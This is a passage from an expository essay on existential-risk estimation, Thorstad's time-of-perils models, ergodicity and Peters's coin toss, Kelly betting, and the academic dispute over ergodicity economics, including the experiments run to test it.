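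Accepting the correction may change little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far their bounds would move if humans needed time to develop science before anyone could study the record. If that development is a single chance event, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the event. This is because survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly have developed science early, and so would see a short history behind them. The record becomes uninformative only if science almost inevitably takes close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even this adjustment is unnecessary, because humans' survival for long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low hazard.

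The dispute is still partly open. Thomas relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and he acknowledges that some theories of anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence) conflict with it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes a continuing difficulty in deciding which population an observer should consider himself typical of. But Thomas's argument is stronger for volcanoes and asteroids. The question matters less for new technologies, because a few decades of survival would be weak evidence of safety with or without a correction.

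### The time of perils

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He put the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk every century, it would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries.

Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay that high. He thinks it can fall as humanity matures, a view that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this view, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now and will stay high for a while, but will drop to a low level if humanity survives that period. The risk need not fall to zero, or even shrink fast enough for its sum over all centuries to be finite. A constant risk of 0.1% per century would still make extinction certain eventually, but it would take about 100,000 years on average.

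Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this hypothesis. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth, from r to 0.9r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of survival rises by 0.1r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus that of everything expected after it. The cut is therefore worth 0.1r × v/r = 0.1v, whatever the value of r. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. The first cut saves more lives this century, but humanity's expected future is much shorter when the risk is that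 high.

Philosophers who think reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important usually cite both the size of the danger and the length of the future. But in this model, a constant high risk makes a long future very unlikely. So if repeated exposure will soon ruin humanity, there is less to gain by surviving the next exposure.

Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger value. If each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount, the same one-tenth cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%, so the cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Reducing the risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, is worth only about 0.56v at 20%.

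The time of perils works better, but only if the perils are short and the safety afterwards is great. With a 20% risk per century during the perils, *High risk, low reward* gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of v:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
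| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second is almost sure to die whatever he does on the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect a steep fall in risk. One is that humanity will grow wiser, or, in Ord's words, acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would cut the risk enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population began acting for everyone, not just its own citizens, it would be protecting twenty times as many people, and he thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change than that.

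Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but the same pessimists complain that they don't.

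Settling other planets is the third. It would protect people against asteroids, but natural risks make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A colony on Mars might offer little protection from a hostile AI or an engineered disease that had already overwhelmed the Earth.

These replies show that a steep fall in risk is unproven, not that it is very unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that risk ever drops to nearly nothing. The table supports the objection. Suppose someone sees a 99% chance that the perils will last fifty centuries, and a 1% chance that they will last two and the risk will then fall to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7v, compared with 0.1v without the 1% case.

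As with any unknown hazard, the lowest possible hazards dominate the long-run average. *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this reasoning to two estimates of the annual risk of extinction, 0.1% from the economist Nicholas Stern and a figure at least ten times lower from Yew-Kwang Ng. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected survival is 5,500 years. Using the average of the two hazards would give only about 1,800 years.

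The arithmetic in Thorstad's models is therefore sound, but a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to undo most of the reduction in value. The size of that chance is an empirical question. Some writers expect advanced AI to end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks, but Thorstad sets that argument aside as too complicated for one paper. If that argument is right, AI could bring the steep fall in risk that the pessimists' position depends on, even though it is the technology many of them fear most.

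## Ergodicity: averages over time and over many copies

The average result for a crowd can be a poor guide to one person's future. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb explains why by comparing 100 people who each spend one evening at a casino with one person who goes on 100 evenings. If the 28th person goes broke, the 29th can still play, but someone who goes broke on the 28th evening cannot play on any of the remaining evenings.

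The ensemble average is the average over many copies of a process at one moment. The time average is the average along one copy over a long time. A process is ergodic if these averages are equal. Throws of a fair die are ergodic, because a thousand people throwing once each will average about 3.5, and so will one person throwing a thousand times. A pension that depends on a single coin toss is not ergodic. Suppose heads pays $1,000 a month for life and tails pays $2,000. The ensemble average is $1,500 every month, but each pensioner's time average is either $1,000 or $2,000.

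The idea comes from the physics of gases. A pressure gauge shows an average over time for one body of gas, but it is much easier to calculate an average over all the states the gas might be in. In the 1870s physicists began to assume they could use the second average in place of the first. According to *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*, justifying this was still a problem sixty years later, when John von Neumann and George Birkhoff published theorems that helped to explain when the substitution works.

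### Peters's coin toss

The standard example of a non-ergodic process in economics is a game that the physicist Ole Peters (2012) presented in *Time for a change*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. A player tosses a fair coin repeatedly with all his wealth at stake. Heads adds 50% to his wealth and tails removes 40%. If he starts with $100, one toss leaves him with $150 or $60, so the mean is $105, a gain of 5%. Two tosses have four equally likely results:

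| First toss | Wealth | Second toss | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $150 | Heads | $225 |
| Heads | $150 | Tails | $90 |
| Tails | $60 | Heads | $90 |
| Tails | $60 | Tails | $36 |

After two rounds the mean is $110.25, which is 5% growth twice over, but three players in four have lost money. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long game about half the tosses are heads, so a typical player's wealth shrinks by 10% every two rounds, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) therefore contrasts a 5% gain per round in the mean with a loss of about 5% per round for any individual who plays for long enough.

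| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10^23 | $1.3 × 10^−21 | 0.014% |

The mean is high because a few players win enormous amounts. Someone who throws 71 heads in 100 tosses turns $100 into about $117 million. Only about 1 player in 62,000 does at least that well, but those players account for more than half of the expected total. A group of 1,000 players has only a 1.6% chance of including one, so its actual average will usually be far below the expected $13,150.

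The mean depends so heavily on these winners that limiting their prizes turns the game's expected profit into a loss. In Marc Elsberg's thriller *GREED*, a stranger in a Berlin bar offers a version in which the players' points rise and fall by Peters's percentages for 100 rounds. Anyone who finishes with more points than he started with doubles his stake. The customers accept because they calculate that the expected score grows 5% a round, when they should have calculated the expected payout. Göll and Hug (2021), in *On a game of chance in Marc Elsberg's thriller "GREED"*, calculate that a player needs at least 56 heads to win. They assume that a losing player keeps a share of his stake proportional to his final score, and find that the average player loses 68% of his stake.

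### Which quantity to average

A process can be ergodic in one quantity and not in another. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average along a single path converges to that value. Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic because its expected value keeps growing, but the change in the logarithm of wealth at each toss is. That change is +0.405 for heads and −0.511 for tails, and it averages −0.053 per toss whether one person tosses many times or many people toss once.

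By this definition, wealth is also non-ergodic in a game that is good to play. Suppose a player with $100 bets $1 on each toss, so that heads always wins him 50 cents and tails always costs him 40. His expected wealth rises by 5 cents a round, so it is not constant. After 100 rounds he has an 86% chance of being ahead, while a player who stakes everything on each toss has an 86% chance of being behind. In the $1 game, the change in wealth per round is ergodic.

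### Shrinking wealth and absorbing ruin

Popular accounts often treat non-ergodicity as another name for irreversible loss. In an interview with the investors' network MOI Global (2024), the author Luca Dellanna defined a situation as ergodic if irreversible losses have no long-term consequences. By that definition Peters's coin toss would be ergodic, because none of its losses are irreversible. The gamble is multiplicative, meaning that gains and losses are proportions of what the player currently holds, so a player can lose 40% any number of times without reaching zero. Thirteen heads in a row would bring a player with 52 cents left after 100 rounds back above $100. The player's chance of ever getting back there is at most about 7%, while a dead roulette player has no chance of recovering.

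The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* gives absorbing states as only one example of how ergodicity can fail. Whether gains are multiplicative and whether a state is absorbing are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible:

| | No absorbing state | An absorbing state |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of a fixed size | $1 bets with unlimited credit | A delivery robot with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip |
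| Gains in proportion to wealth | Peters's coin toss | Staking everything on each toss, to triple it or lose it all |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In the coin toss, a player can solve the problem by staking less. If he bets a quarter of his wealth each time, heads multiplies it by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, so his typical wealth now grows. The robot cannot do anything similar, since carrying fewer parcels would not make the crowd on its route less dangerous. It has to take another route or make fewer trips.

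Real games can combine both problems. Money has a smallest unit, so a real player is out of Peters's game once he has less than a cent. Typical wealth falls that low after about 175 rounds.

### When every path has the same end

The delivery robot example comes from Baumann and colleagues, who give two definitions of ergodicity for a process that produces a reward at each step. Under the strict definition, the ensemble average must equal the time average at every step. Asymptotic ergodicity requires only that the ensemble average approach the time average as the process goes on.

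Baumann and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for each. Their proofs cover Markov chains (processes in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one) with a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the step taken.

- A process is strictly ergodic if it can get from any state to any other, does not run in a fixed cycle, and starts from its long-run distribution of states.
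- A process is asymptotically ergodic if it has only one set of states that it can settle into for good, and does not run in a fixed cycle within that set. It can start anywhere.

An absorbing state is a set of this kind with a single member, so a process is asymptotically ergodic if every path eventually leads to the same absorbing state. The robot on the dangerous route is an example. It earns 90 points for each trip it survives. The average over many robots is 89.1 points on the first trip, but it falls to about 33 on the hundredth and 0.004 on the thousandth as robots are destroyed. Any one robot earns 90 points a trip until it is destroyed and nothing after that, so its average over time also falls to zero. The two long-run averages agree only because every robot is eventually destroyed.

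Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the causes of non-ergodicity, since a process that enters one can't reach any other state. That is right for the strict definition, because the ensemble average on the first trip is 89.1 and the time average is zero. But their proof for asymptotic ergodicity doesn't require every state to be reachable from every other.

Peters's coin toss, which has no absorbing state, is not ergodic even asymptotically. Mean wealth across players grows without limit, while each player's average wealth over time falls to zero. The theorems don't cover this game or the triple-or-nothing game, because wealth in both can take infinitely many values. In triple-or-nothing, everyone eventually goes broke, but the mean still grows by 50% a round. After ten rounds, only 1 player in 1,024 has any money left, yet the mean has risen from $100 to $5,767. When all players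 end in the same absorbing state, the two averages converge only if the survivors' rewards don't grow fast enough to make up for their falling numbers.

A similar example from biology is the contact process, a model of an infection that spreads between neighbours on an infinite grid. *Bootstrapping Nonequilibrium Stochastic Processes* (2025) explains that the state in which everyone is healthy is absorbing. Below a critical infection rate the infection always dies out, and above that rate it can persist. *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems* (2017) proves that the critical rate is positive and finite. Mathematicians in this field call a process ergodic if it approaches the same long-run pattern from any start, so the contact process is ergodic exactly when the infection always dies out.

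The long-run averages are also little help in choosing between policies, even when they agree. A robot with a one-in-a-million hazard lasts 10,000 times as long on average as one with a 1% hazard, but both robots have a long-run average of zero.

### When there are several permanent ends

The time average and the ensemble average never converge to the same value if different paths can end in different permanent states with different rewards. Suppose that in each century a civilisation has a 5% chance of ruin and a 15% chance of reaching lasting safety, and otherwise carries on as before. A quarter of such civilisations will end in ruin and three quarters in safety. If each century scores 1 when the civilisation is alive and 0 when it isn't, the ensemble average approaches 0.75, but the time average of any single history approaches either 0 or 1.

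*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* uses a Markov chain with two absorbing states, extinction and becoming interstellar. Collapse is not absorbing, because a civilisation can rebuild and try again. A companion post, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, therefore focuses on how a catastrophe that leaves survivors would change the chance of eventually reaching a secure state.

The average of 0.75 is useful because it is the probability of ending in safety, even though no civilisation experiences the average itself. If a policy cut the risk of ruin from 5% to 3.75% per century, that probability would rise to 0.8. Someone choosing a policy before the outcome is settled has good reason to care about the difference, even though they will live through only one history.

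### What "non-ergodic" tells a decision maker

If a gamble is non-ergodic, the average over many copies is not a reliable forecast for one history. Someone facing the gamble also needs to know the typical result, how often the gamble repeats, and whether he can share the results with others. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the ensemble average can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources. In the coin toss, even a small group helps. If two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round, they typically lose 0.2% a round, compared with 5% for a player alone. Three players who do the same typically gain 1.6%. But people cannot share a loss in this way if it strikes all of them at once.

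Knowing whether a gamble is ergodic isn't enough to judge whether it is a bad one. The pension that depends on a coin toss is non-ergodic, but both of its outcomes are welcome. The doomed robot is asymptotically ergodic. A long-run result also may not be relevant to a short game, and Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that their methods give little insight into a gamble that someone takes only once.

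A non-ergodic process can still be predictable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a work on the limits of AI, presents ergodicity as the clearest formal way to explain why learning from past data may fail to predict the future. It uses Peters's coin toss as an illustration, but warns that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The coin toss illustrates that failure poorly because its odds never change, so a player can learn them from past tosses and calculate the chance of every possible result a thousand rounds ahead. Past data become misleading when the odds change, which is a different problem from non-ergodicity.

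A risk-neutral player can understand all of this and still choose to play, because for him the small chance of an enormous fortune outweighs the near-certainty of losing almost everything. He has made no mistake about the odds, so anyone who thinks he should refuse must explain what is wrong with how he values the outcomes.

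## Growth-rate betting and the dispute over ergodicity economics

One reply to the risk-neutral player is that he is maximising the wrong quantity. He will live through only one sequence of bets, so he should choose the stake that makes his wealth grow fastest over that sequence. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out that stake in 1956. Ole Peters has since built a general theory of choice, ergodicity economics, on the same idea. His critics accept Kelly's mathematics but reject most of what Peters concludes from it.

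### The Kelly fraction

Suppose a player bets a share f of his wealth at even odds and wins with probability p. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series the share of wins settles near p, so the logarithm of his wealth grows at an average rate per bet of:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The rate is highest where its slope is zero, which is where:

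p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f = 2p − 1

A player who wins 55% of his bets should stake 10% of his wealth each time. At 50% or below the formula gives zero or a negative number, so he should not bet. Here are the results of four stakes for the 55% player, starting with $100:

| Share staked | Growth of mean wealth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Median wealth after 1,000 bets |
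|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% | about $4,300 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50% | about $15,000 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.01% | $87 |
| 40% | 4% | −4.4% | practically nothing |

Mean wealth grows faster the larger the share of his wealth a player stakes, reaching 10% a bet when he stakes everything, but he then goes broke at his first loss. Typical growth peaks at the Kelly fraction and falls to zero at about twice that. Staking half the Kelly fraction reduces typical growth by only a quarter. These results assume that the player can choose how much to stake, which nobody can do in a bet on the whole world.

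Kelly bettors still face a high risk of large losses along the way. In the continuous-time version of the game that Zhang and colleagues analyse, their formula implies that a Kelly player has a 50% chance of falling to half his starting wealth at some point, and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth of it. Betting half the Kelly stake reduces those chances to 12.5% and 0.1%.

Maximizing expected utility gives the same fraction if utility is the logarithm of wealth. The expected logarithm of wealth after one bet is ln(wealth) + g(f), so a person with logarithmic utility chooses the Kelly stake even if he will never bet again. Kelly did not argue this way. As Peters (2011) recounts, he thought utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was studying.

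Other utility functions lead to other stakes. Economists often use a family of functions with a single number, γ, for the degree of risk aversion:

u(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

A bettor with γ = 0 is risk-neutral, and higher values mean more caution. At γ = 1, the logarithm replaces the formula. With a 55% chance of winning, the best stake is the whole bankroll at γ = 0, about 20% of it at γ = 0.5, 10% at γ = 1 and 5% at γ = 2.

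### Almost certain to be ahead

Leo Breiman proved the main theorems about Kelly betting in 1961. In the long run, a Kelly player is almost sure to end up richer than someone who keeps staking a different share of his wealth on the same bets. For any level of confidence short of 100%, there is some number of bets after which the Kelly player is ahead with at least that probability. That number can be large, as these chances for the 55% player show:

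| Number of bets | Chance of being ahead of a player who stakes 5% | Chance of being ahead of a player who stakes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | practically 100% |

The theorem is about who finishes ahead, and it ignores how badly the Kelly player does when he finishes behind. The economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson made this kind of objection in 1974, when other writers were recommending growth as a goal for every investor. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, quotes their description of the hope that this goal would offer "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action". Merton and Samuelson thought the law of large numbers had tempted people into replacing every utility function with the logarithm.

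Kelly betting is too risky for a player with γ = 2. His utility is −1/wealth, so he wants the average of 1/wealth to be as low as possible. Each Kelly bet multiplies that average by 0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 1, so a thousand Kelly bets are no better for him than keeping his $100, even though the median result is about $15,000. Staking 5% a thousand times is as good to him as a certain $1,230. As the Kelly series gets longer, disastrous losing runs become rarer but leave him with less money, and the two effects cancel in the average of 1/wealth.

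In his 2011 paper, Peters answers a related complaint from Samuelson, that the argument for growth assumes infinite time. He says that real periods are finite but can be long, whereas an expected value presupposes infinitely many parallel universes and there is only one. This is a fair reply about infinity, but it doesn't show that the γ = 2 player is wrong, because his reason for staking less holds after any number of bets. Peters and Adamou add that expected-utility maximisers don't maximise utility, since in the long run they are almost sure to end up with less of it than a Kelly player. That is true of the γ = 2 player too, but he accepts a smaller fortune in most cases in exchange for a smaller loss in the worst ones. No theorem about what happens almost surely can show that he is wrong to care about the worst cases.

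### A theory of choice without psychology

Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that economists make "a pernicious error" by assuming that the expected value of wealth shows what happens to a person over time. He instead supposes that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible, and he measures growth in whichever way is ergodic for their circumstances. If gains and losses come in fixed amounts, he uses the change in dollars per unit of time. If they are proportional to wealth, as in his coin toss, he uses the change in the logarithm of wealth per unit of time.

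Peters and Adamou extend this to other wealth dynamics, the rules by which wealth changes. They use the term ergodicity transformation for a function of wealth whose rate of change is ergodic. It is linear for additive dynamics and logarithmic for multiplicative ones. If a person's utility function matches this transformation, maximising expected utility leads to the same choices as maximising growth. They also start from a given utility function, including one that favours risk, and find dynamics that would justify it.

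In standard theory, two people facing the same gamble may choose differently because their utility functions differ, with one more timid than the other. In ergodicity economics, they may choose differently because their wealth changes in different ways. Peters and Adamou suggest that wealth changes roughly additively for a worker with wages and no savings, and multiplicatively for someone with a lot of invested capital. On this view, a worker who becomes an investor should become more cautious even if his preferences stay the same.

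Applying the theory therefore requires knowing how a gamble repeats. Abramowitz (2025) applies these ideas to game theory in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* and states that there is no determinate answer to whether someone should accept a single toss of Peters's coin until we know what happens to his wealth afterwards.

The programme began with the St. Petersburg paradox, a much older puzzle. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $1 if the first toss is heads, $2 if the first heads comes on the second toss, $4 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli's solution, as economists now state it, is to calculate the expected value of the logarithm of the player's wealth. Peters instead calculates the growth rate of the wealth itself. The two methods lead to the same equation, which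 implies that a player with $500 should pay at most about $5.50.

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) deny that expected utility assumes ergodicity. Expected utility ranks probability distributions, and it can do so for one person making a single decision, without requiring that anyone receive the average. People imagine outcomes that never happen whenever they weigh a risk, and they don't need to believe in parallel universes to do so. The best-known justification, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives the expected-utility formula from conditions on a person's preferences, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The derivation doesn't involve averages over time or over people.

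On this point Doctor and colleagues are right, and Peters's criticism of the foundations of economics fails. But von Neumann and Morgenstern did not specify which utility function a person has. Proponents of ergodicity economics try to predict it from the person's circumstances, and experiments can test those predictions.

### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, ran the first such test, in a brain scanner at a Copenhagen hospital. Their analysis covers 18 people, who played for real money on two days and started each day with 1,000 kroner (about $155). They first watched a series of nine abstract images, each of which always had the same effect on their balance. On one day, an image added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other it multiplied the balance by a factor between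 about one half and two.

The participants then made 312 choices a day, each between two gambles. Each gamble was a pair of images, with a 50% chance of getting either one. The results stayed hidden until the end of the day, when the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to each participant's balance.

Meder and colleagues used the choices to estimate each person's γ. Ergodicity economics predicts a γ of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, while a stable utility function predicts the same γ on both. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Every participant's estimate rose, and the average rise was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17.

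A simpler count, of the choices where linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles, fits the theory less well. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time, as predicted. On the additive day they chose it 49% of the time, although the theory predicts they would mostly avoid it.

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the experiment on several grounds:

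- The analysis treated every choice as if it were the only one and its result were paid out at once. In fact participants received only a final sum, so the right calculation is over final sums.
- Multiplying is harder to do in one's head than adding. Participants may have been less sure of the odds on the multiplicative day, and people tend to avoid gambles with uncertain odds.
- The experimenters replaced sequences that ended outside a range of 0 to 4,000 kroner, so the dynamics were not fully additive or multiplicative.

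They also pointed out that economists have known for decades of experiments that contradict expected utility, so one more would not overturn the field.

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a larger sample and registered their plan in advance. They kept the balance on screen throughout, applied the result of every choice immediately and paid in proportion to the final balance. They also removed the limits on what participants could see while learning the images.

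| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Estimated γ, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated γ, multiplicative | 1.15 | 1.06 |

All 58 participants were more cautious in the multiplicative session. They did about equally well in both sessions on easy test questions about the images, which is some evidence that neither set was harder to learn. But multiplicative outcomes may be harder to combine, and the analysis still treats each choice separately. Peters co-authored the new study, and Oliver Hulme worked on both studies, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result.

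Personality still mattered, as people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other (correlation 0.44). Two other experiments gave weaker support. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), people became more cautious under multiplicative dynamics only when they had to decide quickly. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave people a favourable multiplicative game in which the Kelly stake was 20%. According to Skjold and colleagues, the average stake was about 15%, but it varied widely.

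These results are good evidence that people's caution depends on how gains accumulate, which a single fixed γ per person can't explain. They leave open whether growth is what people should want, which is the subject of the remaining objections.

### Half a cent or ten million dollars

Doctor and colleagues ask readers to choose between two processes that each start with $10,000 and last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so it always leaves less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each time that it multiplies wealth by 10^−200,000 instead. B has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million and otherwise leaves essentially nothing.

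Almost everyone would choose B, but A has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten per round, A's growth rate is −3 and B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19.

The growth rate does rank the two correctly if the rounds never stop. B's disaster happens once every 10,000 rounds on average and wipes out the gains of 200,000 good rounds. Peters and Adamou define their criterion by what happens after a long enough time, so a defender can say that three rounds are too few to apply it. If so, the criterion also doesn't apply to many important decisions, because they involve only a few rounds.

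A person with logarithmic utility would also choose A. Under this utility function, a fall from a cent to a hundredth of a cent is as bad as a fall from $10,000 to $100. An economist who dislikes that result can use another utility function, but ergodicity economics doesn't allow this because multiplicative dynamics require the logarithm.

### Portfolios and spending

Toda compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. An investor puts a fraction θ of his wealth in stocks, with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe asset that pays r. He keeps θ constant and cares only about his final wealth.

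| Approach | What the investor maximises | Best share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodicity economics | r + (μ − r)θ − σ²θ²/2 | (μ − r) / σ² |
| Expected utility with risk aversion γ | r + (μ − r)θ − γσ²θ²/2 | (μ − r) / (γσ²) |

The formulas give the same share when γ is 1. If stocks return 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset pays 2%, the growth-maximising share is 125%, so the investor borrows to buy more stocks. An investor with γ = 2 holds 62.5%, and one with γ = 5 holds 25%. The growth formula makes the stronger prediction that everyone with the same view of the market holds the same share.

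Toda accepts that this prediction is testable but argues that ergodicity economics offers little else. He describes a person who earns, spends and invests in youth, middle age and retirement. Given a utility function, a graduate student in economics could calculate how much that person should spend in each period and how to invest the rest. Toda doubts that growth maximisation can answer these questions, and concludes that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it produces so few testable predictions.

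Peters and Adamou argue that their model is falsifiable because a change in dynamics should change a person's apparent utility function. The experiments support them, since participants could easily have been equally cautious in both sessions, so "pseudoscience" is too strong. Toda's objection about spending is harder to answer. Taken literally, the model implies that a person who wants his wealth to grow as fast as possible should spend nothing. Doctor and colleagues similarly note that people try to avoid sharp drops in income and spend more while raising children. Peters and Adamou's extension covers more kinds of wealth dynamics but still assumes that people care only about wealth.

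### Whether the long run removes the problem

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty has to include psychology, and that Peters and his colleagues misunderstand how utility theories work.

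Eleven supporters of the programme, including Peters, replied in the same journal (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They took the criticism to be that ergodicity economics avoids the problem of uncertainty by looking only at a long run in which none is left. They answered that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that the experiments show its predictions differ from those of expected utility. Ford and Kay responded in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that the eleven had misread them and that their criticism still stood.

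The 55% player's Kelly bets help explain how the two sides could disagree about something so basic. After 1,000 bets, the middle 95% of results range from about $31 to $7.3 million. After 100,000 bets, the average growth rate is between 0.44% and 0.56% per bet in 95% of cases, but the fortunes at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of more than 10^53. Uncertainty about wealth keeps growing even as uncertainty about the average growth rate shrinks toward zero. Hulme and colleagues are therefore right that plenty of uncertainty remains. But a rule based only on the growth rate gives no weight to the spread of fortunes, and how much that spread matters depends on the person. Ford and Kay have the stronger argument on that point.

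Ford also objects, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that work on ergodicity economics wrongly treats expected utility as suitable only for static problems. Each possible final fortune after a hundred rounds of a multiplicative game has a known probability, so anyone with a utility function can calculate the expected utility of playing.

### Betting near an absorbing floor

Kelly's derivation assumes that play can always continue. Real investors often have a floor, such as a level of losses at which a lender forces them to sell. In Zhang and colleagues' model, play stops if wealth falls to a threshold L, and the player is left with a smaller sum S. He chooses one fixed stake at the start to maximise the expected logarithm of his final wealth. Compared with the same game without a floor, he loses:

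(chance of hitting the floor) × ln(L/S) + (growth rate) × (average playing time lost)

A larger stake increases both the chance of hitting the floor and the playing time lost. The growth rate peaks at the Kelly fraction, so a slightly smaller stake barely lowers it but reduces both the chance of hitting the floor and the lost time. The best stake is therefore below the Kelly fraction whenever wealth could reach the floor before the game ends.

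For the 55% player over a very long game, the best stake is 10% if there is no floor, about 8.3% if he starts with 7.4 times the floor, and about 6.8% if he starts with 2.7 times the floor. With a severe penalty at the floor, the best stake first falls as the game gets longer, because there is more time to hit the floor. It then partly recovers, because a single penalty matters less when there is more growth to gain.

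An observer who didn't know about the floor would think these players unusually timid, and would estimate a γ of about 1.5 for the first and 1.2 for the second, though both are maximising the same logarithm as a Kelly player. This supports Peters's claim that the effects of circumstances can be mistaken for personality, but the players in Zhang and colleagues' model still maximise an expected utility. The same effect may also bear on the experiments, in which participants were slightly more cautious than predicted in the additive sessions. Skjold and colleagues speculate that this is because running out of money has consequences in real life that it didn't have in the game.

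The theorem depends on wealth moving continuously, so that it meets the floor exactly. With separate bets, a player can jump past it. Suppose the floor is $100 and anyone who reaches or falls below it is left with $90. A player with $105 who stakes 22% and loses would have about $82 without the floor, so the floor leaves him about $8 better off. When a player is close to the floor and reaching it loses him this little, the best stake can be above the Kelly fraction. As S shrinks towards zero, however, the penalty ln(L/S) grows without limit. If the floor left him with nothing, a player with logarithmic utility would refuse any bet that might take him there, however favourable.

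## Whether expected utility already accounts for ruin

The delivery robot that Baumann and colleagues describe does better on the safe route over a long career, even though the direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. The 89-point average doesn't count the deliveries that a destroyed robot will never make. If 99 more deliveries are due after this one, they would earn 7,920 points by the safe route. A 1% chance of losing them lowers the expected total by about 79 points, while the direct route adds only about 9 on this trip.

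A robot that can switch between routes does best by taking the safe route until 11 trips remain and the direct route after that, when it has less than 910 points of future earnings to lose. Over 100 trips this plan averages 8,053 points, compared with 8,000 for always taking the safe route and 5,649 for always taking the direct one. If the owner can replace the robot, then over a long career he should send it on the direct route only if a new one costs less than the same 910 points.

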